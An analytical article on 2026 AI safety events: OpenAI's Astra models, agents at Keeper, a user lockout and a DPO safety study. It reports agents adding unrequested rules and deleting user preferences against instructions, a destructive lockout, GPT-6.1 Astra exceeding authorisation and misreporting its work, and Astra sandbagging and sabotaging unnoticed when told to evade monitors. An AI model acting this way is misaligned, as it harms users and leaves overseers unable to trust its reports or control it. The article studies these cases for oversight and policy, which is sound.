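On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level, and on September 1 it announced that Astra had done so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have learned about some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

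On the new version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Sol had scored 78.5% on the old version, which had therefore greatly understated the gap between the two models. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

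This evidence mostly concerns browsers and operating systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether it covered "many" critical systems. The designation is fairly credible because it required OpenAI to do more before selling the model, although a perfect hacking score also helps to advertise it.

OpenAI can release a model at the Critical level, but it must have stronger safeguards in place during development and before the model goes on sale. OpenAI says these have to cover people who use the model to attack others and the model's own unauthorized actions, which can do harm inside the company before any customer has access. It had already paused some training in August to strengthen its defenses. On September 1 it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two days later it began the release.

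### What the public got and what Daybreak members got

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Says it can't rule out that Astra will reach the Critical level |
| September 1 | Designates Astra as its first Critical model |
| September 3 | Releases Astra to a limited set of organizations |
| About a week later | Offers Astra in ChatGPT Work, Codex (its coding agent) and the API |
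| September 28 | Confirms that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 17 | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The public version of Astra reviews code for security problems and writes patches. It refuses more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a flaw. Defenders also write these exploits to check that a reported flaw is real and that a patch fixes it.

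OpenAI has a verified access program for such work, called Daybreak. Business Today (2026) reported that it launched in May with three levels, ranging from the standard GPT-5.5 to a specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking skills, and planned to extend access through a level called Daybreak Blue. In early September, it said it would introduce less restrictive safeguards within weeks, so that defenders could use Astra to analyze malware and confirm that flaws were real.

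Anthropic sends flagged Fable requests to a weaker model, while OpenAI relies heavily on training Astra itself to refuse. In tests with jailbreaks, before any classifier checked the requests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This spares most customers from the strictest limits, but Astra will also refuse more requests from a security researcher whose account OpenAI has misjudged.

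OpenAI cited safety as a reason for releasing Astra in stages, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited start would also let the company add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". The wait annoyed customers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Most customers waited about a week, and part of that delay may have been due to computing capacity rather than safety.

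### How well Astra stays within its task

Withholding exploit-writing capability from the public does little to stop an agent from exceeding its task, so OpenAI also had to show that Astra behaves well. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face, and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. Astra never went after those targets in these tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, did so in 56% of tests according to OpenAI's September 1 figure and 48% according to its September 3 figure.

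Another test used computer tasks that OpenAI had selected because they tend to provoke misbehavior. OpenAI ran it with and without auto-review, its automatic check on risky actions:

| Model | Rate of bad outcomes without auto-review | With auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Astra had bad outcomes less often without auto-review (2.4%) than Sol did with it (4.3%). But auto-review prevented about 80% of Sol's bad outcomes and only 25% of Astra's. In the worked example at the start, *f* was the share of errors that get past the barrier. Here it rose from about 20% for Sol (4.3 ÷ 22.0) to 75% for Astra (1.8 ÷ 2.4). The 75% is rough because it depends on a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Still, a customer who had measured how much auto-review helped with Sol would probably have expected it to help more with Astra than it did.

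Astra's lead over Sol was smaller on work that OpenAI had not designed to provoke misbehavior. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a less favorable result from an outside test. In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. This finding and OpenAI's 0% can both be right, because a model that avoids one kind of forbidden target may still attack another. Customers should therefore not treat the 0% as a general rate.

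OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools for a customer, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". If the monitor flags something, ChatGPT and Codex users may have to approve the action, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time.

The monitor may be less reliable with Astra than with earlier models. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes sabotaged tasks unnoticed. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has seen these behaviors mostly when it asked for them, and Astra still seems to struggle to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But as Astra gets better at controlling its reasoning, the monitor becomes less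 valuable, while OpenAI still pays to run it on every task.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle longer and harder tasks with less human help. OpenAI's tests found that it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, and used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

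The update had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain explained that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

If training rewards an agent for getting past obstacles, the agent may learn to get past missing permissions as well as expired passwords, since both stop its work and can look alike to it. OpenAI has not established that this happened here and said it would investigate the cause. But it had found rewards of this kind in earlier training when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

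The two faults also make each other worse. A vague report matters less if the agent did only what it was told, and a user can repair some unauthorized actions if the agent reports them. With GPT-6.1 Astra, a user might not have learned that there was anything to repair.

### Why a request filter would not have helped

OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra because the danger it was most worried about comes from particular requests. A classifier can recognize many requests for an exploit, and Daybreak can limit who may make them. GPT-6.1 Astra could cause harm even when the request was harmless. Suppose a user asks the agent to finish a sales report, but one of the files is missing. The agent uploads the company's customer list to an outside service to try to reconstruct the file. Filtering requests wouldn't prevent this, because a filter should allow a request for a sales report.

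Verified access would not have helped either. A fallback model needs something to trigger it, and here nothing looks wrong until the agent acts.

A monitor that checks actions could have caught some of these cases, and OpenAI already had one running for Astra. In an invented example, GPT-6 Astra exceeds its scope in 100 of 100,000 tasks, the update does so in 500, and the monitor stops 90% of these cases. Customers would face 10 unauthorized actions and 90 interruptions with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 50 unauthorized actions and 450 interruptions with the update. The update would be more persistent, but the monitor would stop it five times as often. If the update was also better at avoiding the monitor, more than 50 unauthorized actions would get through.

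OpenAI could perhaps have sold the update as a chatbot without tools. That would have prevented most unauthorized actions, but it would also have removed the main reason to buy the model. Users would still have had a problem if the chatbot misreported how it reached an answer.

### What customers got instead

OpenAI gave no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra when it confirmed the cancellation, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI did release a cheaper 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what it charged for GPT-6 Astra.

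OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers got an updated flagship between two and a half and seven weeks later than they would have in October. It was also cheaper. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports these results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models:

| Model | Overall score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
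| GPT-6 Astra | About 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |

By November, customers could therefore get roughly the old flagship's performance for a sixth of the cost. A few weeks without GPT-6.1 Astra seem a small loss by comparison, though the delay would have mattered more to customers with tasks that only the update could do.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have corrected one of the two faults better than the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. For example, an agent might say it has tested a program without mentioning that half of the tests would not run.

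OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse on this measure than the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than the cancelled model, or OpenAI may consider an omission less serious than a false claim. Jain did not give OpenAI's standard as a number, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard.

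thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since newer models are better at recognizing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of suspecting a test than its predecessor, and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. As with Mythos 5.2, that makes a good score less reassuring.

OpenAI has become stricter about hacking. The new models resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. At launch, it planned to offer reduced refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. Defenders who had expected wider access after September would have found it harder to get permission for the newest model.

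### Stated reasons and commercial ones

OpenAI explained each decision by safety or by the quality of the product. Outsiders can point to commercial reasons for all of them:

| Decision | Reasons OpenAI gave | Reasons an outsider might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Release GPT-6 Astra in stages | Preventing misuse, and time to add computing capacity | Getting a new flagship out quickly, even with limits |
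| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its scope and misreporting its work | Avoiding another public incident |
| Release GPT-6.2 Astra | Better professional work at lower cost | Catching up with rivals and impressing investors |

Some evidence supports the inferences in the right-hand column. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace, and that it was trying to recover after the Hugging Face attack. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had passed GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower launch price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that Anthropic's stock market debut was days away.

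None of this shows that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before it was safe. A company with a good model and a good safety case would also want to launch before a rival's listing. The cancellation also cannot be the only reason OpenAI lost ground, because its own launch table in September already showed Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on that index, 65.7 to 61.2.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release, especially since it came the day before the company's developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if restraint were expensive, because the company had a new flagship on sale and another update on the way. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel. The decision would be harder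 for a model that customers loved, that behaved badly only toward outsiders, and that had no replacement.

Anthropic's policy explicitly takes competition into account. Until February 2026, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its revised Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may only lose its customers to a careless one. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all adopted the rule, none would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index.

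In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined calls for the industry to slow down. A joint slowdown would answer the objection to pausing alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. That single delay suggests that Meta will hold back a model it considers unready, but not that it would do so while losing customers to a rival.

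Companies also tend to undervalue restraint because others bear part of the damage. In an invented example, releasing a model a month early earns its developer an extra $100 million, and a serious incident would cost $2 billion. The developer would pay $500 million of that, and others would bear the rest, as Hugging Face bore damage from the July attack. The developer gains by waiting only if an early release raises the chance of an incident by more than 20 percentage points (100 ÷ 500). When everyone's losses are counted, waiting is worthwhile above 5 points (100 ÷ 2,000).

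The 5-point threshold is too high if much of the revenue would otherwise have gone to rivals with a similar model. If that share is $80 million of the $100 million, the early release adds only about $20 million of value, and the threshold falls to 1 point. Making developers pay for more of the damage would lower their threshold from 20 points. An agreement to slow down together would also lower it, because fewer customers could leave for a company that had released sooner.

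## Keeper and a locked-out user: harm attributed to an agent's caution

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded limits its users had set. In November 2026, people at two startups complained about agents that had acted against their users, apparently out of caution. The matchmaking company Keeper said Claude agents had discarded what its members had written about skin tone. Simeon Campos said a group of agents working together had locked his cofounder out of his own system. If caution caused these harms, stricter training against misuse could cause more of them.

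### What Keeper says happened

Keeper's members can describe the looks they want in a partner. On November 27 its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, wrote on X that Claude had silently added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone. He later posted a timeline and four redacted exhibits. The website Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that an engineer had pulled the timeline from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and code history, and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had summarized it. The table gives Keeper's own account:

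| Date in 2026 | Events, according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| October 15 | An engineer tells Claude to test every looks preference that members list, including skin tone |
| October 20 | The machine learning lead says to keep every preference unless it hurts accuracy, and Claude agrees. An hour later, one of its helper agents labels ethnicity a "protected trait" and shelves it by default. Half an hour after that, another helper adds skin tone |
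| October 22 | Claude shortens a Slack update for Keeper's leaders, and the mention of skin tone disappears. It tells the engineer that skin-tone preferences will stay. Hours later, its review agent says a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deletes them anyway. Claude reports that it has fixed "two real problems" |
| November 19 | Claude drafts a message telling the lead that every preference is in. Eleven minutes later it notes that one in seven sampled members has no usable looks preferences left |
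| November 20 | A different agent, working on a new task, picks up the rule that "skin tone is protected" |

Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they want lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the loss included traits other than skin tone, because the code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. For example, a member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes too.

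The 6.5% is less than half of the one in seven (14%) that Claude noted on November 19. That sample may have been small or unusual. The rule also discarded features that Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles, which may have left some of those members with no usable preferences.

Keeper immediately began restoring the preferences, so the original answers presumably survived. If so, the lasting harm would be up to five weeks of matches that ignored some members' preferences. Kozloski also accused Claude of intentionally sabotaging Keeper's model for estimating IQ, but Mint reports that he had not released the logs for that claim.

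### Whether the change was silent

A commentator called Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputes the word "silently". On October 22, Claude told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and one line in the summary sent for code review noted the change. Kozloski replied that nobody had requested the rule. He also said no human had read every line of the code, because Keeper ships about a million lines a week.

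Crémieux is right that Claude disclosed the change, but the November 19 draft contradicted that disclosure. Keeper had also made it easy to miss a one-line warning. At 500 lines an hour, 50 people would need a 40-hour week to read a million lines. A bot had checked this code instead.

Automated tests might not have helped either. One of Kozloski's exhibits is a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of code. In it, the code removes the preference for light skin and blue eyes, which is apparently the result required to pass. If agents write both a rule and its test, passing the test shows only that the code follows the rule.

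Keeper would have done better to count the members with a usable looks preference before and after each change, and hold back any change that reduced the number by more than 1%. That would have caught a 6.5% drop, whatever the agent's reason for the change, while delaying very little other work.

Some people had little sympathy for Keeper. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* mentions a social media user who mocked Kozloski for complaining that Claude wouldn't help build a skull-measuring app. An agent could reasonably ask whether a matchmaker should use skin tone at all. But the agent that changed the code overrode both the lead's instruction to keep every preference and the judgment of Claude's own review agent that a human should decide.

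### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He wrote that some of the reports resembled what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". Soha reports that Arbus also confirmed a limit on Fable 5.2's AI research skills, which thezvi had only suspected, but said that overcaution also appeared in Anthropic's own work and in models without this limit, such as Opus 5.5.

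Keeper's log of code changes lists Opus 5.5 as co-author of the change, so if Arbus is right, the limit on Fable 5.2 can't explain the change. Anthropic would also have little reason to sabotage its own staff. But these are the company's claims about its own models. Arbus was also commenting on a group of complaints, so his reply isn't a finding about Keeper.

Overcaution plausibly explains how the rule spread. On long projects, agents often pass each other summaries instead of full records. One helper's view that skin tone should be protected can become the statement that it is protected, and the next agent may not know that nobody at Keeper decided this. Recording who made each rule would let an agent give an instruction from the lead more weight than a helper's suggestion.

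The explanation works less well for the misleading reports. Claude could have kept to its rule and still told the lead plainly that it was leaving preferences out. Inaccurate reporting is a separate fault, and reducing overcaution might not correct it.

Calling the behavior "overcaution" also makes it sound milder than it was. If Claude had refused to work with skin tone, it would have left the preferences alone. Instead, it changed a product against instructions, which is an unauthorized action even if the purpose was to protect someone.

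Arbus said users can ask Claude to review and remove the rules it has made for itself, and that Anthropic is working to reduce overcaution in future models. But a user first has to suspect that such rules exist, and Keeper apparently didn't for about five weeks.

### Audits and confessions

Kozloski found the rule by asking Neon to audit Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models", wording that suggested what Neon should find. Neon could find a rule that contradicted Keeper's instructions, but it could not tell from the code whether anyone had intended harm, because a malicious rule and a misguided one can look identical. The audit was still useful because it led Keeper to a change that people could check.

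Other developers' audits were harder to interpret. A developer known as Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes, about a third, as "security theater". We can't tell whether that share is unusual without a similar audit of code written by people.

The game developer Youssof Al Toukhi blamed Claude for 58 policies in his game, including one that treated a draft consultation paper as law. But his own audit attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents, and the rest to his teammates or to defaults that nobody had built yet.

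The pixel artist Astropulse compared results instead. An image model that Claude had helped build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. This looks like better evidence, but Arbus replied that the Neon session had started from Claude's work. Neon may have benefited from that work, including its mistakes. A fairer test would have Claude and Neon each do the same task from scratch several times, with a grader who doesn't know which model produced each result.

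Confessions are even weaker evidence, as they were at PocketOS. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," after a user pressed it about the Keeper story. This Claude had presumably taken no part in Keeper's project and was responding to the user's description. It added that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive", which undercuts its claim, since sabotage implies intent. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that chatbots almost always apologize when challenged, even if they made the right choice.

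Breunig also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people at the forefront of AI, partly because of its limits on research. Independent tests would do more to restore that trust than a denial would. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster technological progress, asked Anthropic for such tests.

### The lockout

Campos runs a startup with the AI safety researcher known as Davidad. He described the lockout in one post and wrote about it again on November 22, under the name simeon_c, in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026). The title adapts a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) adds that the lockout lasted more than 24 hours.

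Neither the follow-up nor hadad's post names the model, describes what the agents did step by step or mentions a reply from the developer. Those details matter because a lockout can have different causes. An agent might lock out a user because it judged his request dangerous, or it might change a password as a routine precaution and lose the new one. The second would be an ordinary mistake, which loosening the safeguards against misuse would not prevent.

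### Campos's proposed trade-off

Campos thinks the lockout results directly from safeguards against misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests even when a skilled person keeps trying to trick them. He argues that no human could resist such pressure so well without becoming paranoid. A model trained this way may therefore become hostile even toward honest users whose work comes near a forbidden subject. He compares the effect to trauma.

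If he is right, preventing misuse trades off against preventing misaligned action, because the training that stops a criminal also makes the model more likely to act against everyone else. He suspects such training could also produce "Omohundro drives", which are tendencies, such as self-preservation and gathering power, that help a system achieve almost any goal.

This causal claim is untested. Campos infers it from a single incident, and his comparison with human trauma doesn't show that a language model responds to training in the same way. The general idea is reasonable, though, because what a model learns in training spreads to other situations, as happened when Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating.

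Some evidence from OpenAI points against a steep trade-off. GPT-6 Astra refused far more forbidden hacking requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it misbehaved far less often in tests designed to provoke it. But OpenAI had changed much else between the two models, and these tests did not specifically measure hostility toward users. The UK AI Security Institute's results were less favorable to Astra.

Campos also points out that many recent incidents involved hacking or tests of hacking. A simpler explanation is that developers give agents hacking tools and difficult targets in these tests, so an agent that misbehaves can do more damage. Strong safeguards against misuse also probably didn't cause the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had loosened them for that test.

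Other complaints about Claude look more like ordinary over-refusal than hostility. According to La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de “sabotear” su trabajo* (2026), Pietro Schirano, who runs the design platform MagicPath, said Claude abandons legitimate research when it touches on biology or cybersecurity. An agent that abandons a task fails its user, but it doesn't act against them as it would by locking them out.

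### How to test the trade-off

Campos proposes three studies. In the first, researchers would write prompts on topics ranging from close to hacking to clearly unrelated to it, and measure how often the model acts against the user. He predicts that this rate will rise steeply as the topics get close to hacking. Outside researchers could run this study without a developer's help.

Every agent would need the same tools, because an agent that controls passwords has more ways to lock someone out than one that only edits text. Researchers could give all the agents the same administrator access, then ask some to summarize a sales report and others a report on ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. If only the agents given the ransomware report locked out their users, the subject would be a likely cause.

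The study would also have to be large. Suppose an agent acts against its user in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks and 5 of every 1,000 tasks near hacking. With 100 runs of each kind of task, researchers would most likely see no cases in either group. With 3,000 runs of each, they would expect about 3 cases and 15, which is probably enough to tell the rates apart.

In the second study, OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used its models. Each could double its own figure to get a rough total for closed models, which are available only through their developers. If the total exceeded 50%, Campos would consider it obvious that developers should remove the cyber safeguards trained into the model. Adding the two companies' figures would be better than doubling either. If one found 30% and the other 10%, doubling would give 60% or 20%, while the sum is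 40%.

More seriously, this measure counts only the attacks that got through. In an invented example, criminals try 1,000 attacks with closed models, and safeguards stop 900. Another 60 attacks succeed with open models. Closed models then account for 100 of the 160 successful attacks, or 63%, which is above Campos's threshold. But removing the safeguards could raise the number of successful attacks to as many as 1,060. Developers also need to know how many attacks they prevent.

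The third study would compare models with different amounts of safety training, each under several content filters, from none to very strict. Campos suspects, though only weakly, that filters alone might cause some of the paranoia, because a filter can end the session of the agent that triggers it. One reason to doubt this is that stopping an agent doesn't change the model's weights, so a filter could have this effect only if the model had encountered such filters in training or learned of them during the task.

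Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would be useful for part of the third study, because any difference in how they treat users would probably come from Fable's filters. The comparison couldn't measure the effect of refusals trained into the model, which both versions share.

### The proposal to remove cyber safeguards

Campos's best guess is that developers should remove most cyber safeguards, including the filters that end a session, while helping companies strengthen their defenses. For biology, he would keep the classifiers and remove only the safeguards trained into the model. He accepts that unskilled attackers would get better hacking tools, but argues that defenders would gain too, and that sophisticated attackers already get around the safeguards. He says the best policy probably lies between the extremes and should depend on experiments.

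His hypothesis doesn't require removing so much. If training causes the hostility, developers could reduce that training and let a separate classifier block dangerous requests, as he recommends for biology. The classifier would still block some legitimate defensive work, but attackers wouldn't get unrestricted access. Removing the cyber filters as well makes sense only if they also cause hostility, or if the harm they prevent is smaller than the value of the work they block.

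### Refusals that don't harm the user

hadad proposes a narrower rule that would help even if Campos is wrong. An agent that won't do a task should stop and tell the user. It should not lock him out, damage his work or leave notes to prevent other agents from finishing it. The company that provides the model may still ban an account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities, but the agent should not make that decision. hadad allows for possible exceptions in very extreme cases.

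Under this rule, Claude could have told Keeper that it wouldn't work with skin-tone preferences. Keeper could then have changed its instructions, given the work to a person or used another model. The one-line note about dropped preferences didn't give Keeper those options, because Claude went ahead without waiting for an answer.

The strongest reason for the rule is that an agent can be wrong about who is doing harm, and attackers can exploit this. If an agent locks out anyone it believes to be a criminal, an attacker can get an innocent user locked out just by planting a file that incriminates them. hadad gives the example of a hospital where an agent doing routine maintenance mistakes the work for an attack and locks everyone out of the medical records. Staff might not be able to persuade it to restore access, because developers train models to resist persuasive arguments.

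Destructive refusals also do little to stop criminals, who can run an agent in a virtual machine where it can't damage anything they care about. The rule should therefore barely increase misuse. It may even help the developer commercially, since businesses won't tolerate an agent that might shut down their systems, and they might switch to a less careful company.

hadad also counts some fallbacks to weaker models as destructive refusals. An attacker could hide text about hacking in a web page that an agent is going to read. If the text triggers a safeguard and a weaker model takes over, that model may be easier to trick with the attacker's other instructions. This is a real drawback of the fallback that Fable uses. When the suspicious text comes from a document instead of the user, it would be safer to pause the agent and ask.

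Stopping can also do damage. If the hospital's agent had already taken the records offline for maintenance, stopping then would leave the doctors without them, just as a lockout would. An agent should therefore raise objections before it starts. If it has to stop partway through, it should first restore the system to a working state or hand the job to a person.

Developers can train models to follow this rule, but customers shouldn't rely on the training alone. A company can keep one administrator account whose password and permissions no agent can change. The account wouldn't prevent an agent from locking someone out, but it would let the company restore his access in minutes rather than a day, whether the lockout was a refusal or a mistake.

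## Experiments that measure safety and helpfulness together

Campos's theory that safeguards make agents hostile is untested, but researchers have measured how much less useful agents become when they are made safer. Vendors rarely publish safety and usefulness results for the same tasks. Anthropic's sandbox test, for example, didn't measure how much permitted work the safer models no longer did. Academic experiments measure both, but mostly with smaller models and simulated tools.

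### Training for safety, then for helpfulness

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether training agents to be helpful would undo their earlier safety training. Research on chatbots had suggested it would, because even training on harmless data can weaken a chatbot's refusals.

The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 jobs with simulated tools. Most are legitimate requests that leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. When the agent chooses a tool, another language model generates a simulated result. After the agent signals that it has finished, a judge model reads the whole record and scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. The judge, unlike the agent, is given a list of the task's likely risks.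 Plaut removed every mention of safety from the helpfulness instructions, so an agent could get full marks for helpfulness even if it finished the job dangerously.

Given the metformin request, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order. It scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose instead and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

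The training method was direct preference optimization, or DPO. It uses pairs of records from the same task, one better than the other, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Plaut ran 27 models on every task to collect 3,888 records, and paired those whose scores differed by at least two points. For each pair, DPO adjusts the model to minimize

−log *σ*( *β* [ log (*π*(*y*⁺) ÷ *π*₀(*y*⁺)) − log (*π*(*y*⁻) ÷ *π*₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

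where *y*⁺ is the better record and *y*⁻ the worse one. The model gives a record the probability *π* now and gave it *π*₀ before this round of training, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability from the worse record to the better one. A smaller *β* lets the model move further from where it started.

Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The judges were Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini. A model trained on one judge's scores got its final grade from the other, so it couldn't do well just by learning that judge's quirks.

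These are the averages for the four models, calculated from Plaut's published scores with *β* at 0.05:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original models) | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survived by comparing the models that had both rounds of training with those that had only one:

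(2.24 − 1.48) ÷ (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 84%

The result would be 0% if helpfulness training had erased the whole safety gain and 100% if it had left safety unchanged. The average was also 84% with *β* at 0.1, though individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

### What the 84% does and doesn't show

This is somewhat encouraging for developers who train models in stages, because later training need not erase earlier safety training. But safety training lowered helpfulness by about 0.7 points while raising the safety score by about 1.0, and the helpfulness training that followed recovered less than a fifth of that loss. Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounts for 77% of the variation (*R*² = 0.77). Rewarding both qualities at once only moved the models to another point on that line.

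The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to reduce the models' safety. When Plaut applied it to the original models, three became slightly more helpful and Llama 3.1 8B became less helpful, so average helpfulness didn't improve. Training that does so little for helpfulness probably wouldn't remove much safety either. Plaut doubts this explanation but can't rule it out. A better test would use helpfulness training that clearly makes the original models more helpful, and then measure how much safety remains.

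An agent can score 3 for both safety and helpfulness if it uses its tools to find the right dose before changing the order. The downward line therefore also doesn't show that agents in general must trade safety for helpfulness at a fixed rate. Some larger models came fairly close to scoring 3 for both. Averaged over the two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were equally helpful, at about 2.58, but GPT-5 scored 2.45 for safety and GPT-4.1 scored 1.56. OpenAI changed a great deal between those models, so we can't tell from this comparison what made GPT-5 safer, but a developer can evidently add almost a full point of safety on this benchmark without losing helpfulness.

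The small models may have failed to do this because checking takes more skill than stopping. To look up a dose, an agent has to work out which record to read and how to use the answer, whereas any model can learn to ask. Plaut also had fewer examples of agents doing well on both measures, with 2,000 to 3,600 pairs compared with more than 10,000 for each measure alone.

Part of the measured trade-off comes from the scoring. A ToolEmu task ends when the agent asks the user a question, so asking usually lowers the helpfulness score by a point. In actual use, asking would delay the task by a few seconds if the user is at the keyboard, but the delay might be eight hours if the agent is working overnight.

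### Simulated tools and model judges

An emulator can only simulate behavior that it has some basis for predicting. An emulator of a cloud provider, for example, would probably not have included Railway's practice of keeping a volume's backups inside the volume. Plaut found that changing the emulator made little difference to the scores, which shows that the emulators agree with one another, but they could all differ from real systems in the same way.

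The judges agreed less on the original models' average safety score, which Qwen 3 32B put at 1.57 and GPT-5 mini at 1.13. Both found that safety training helped, so the improvement is more reliable than the scores themselves. Qwen 3 32B scored poorly on safety when it was tested as an agent, and it may overlook the same dangers as a judge. The list of risks helps with this, but only for risks that somebody foresaw.

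Before any new training, all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, including models that their developers had already trained to be safe. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. This supports the distinction between misuse and mistakes, since a model that has learned to refuse criminals hasn't necessarily learned to avoid mistakes, for example by checking a dose.

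### Defenses that backfire

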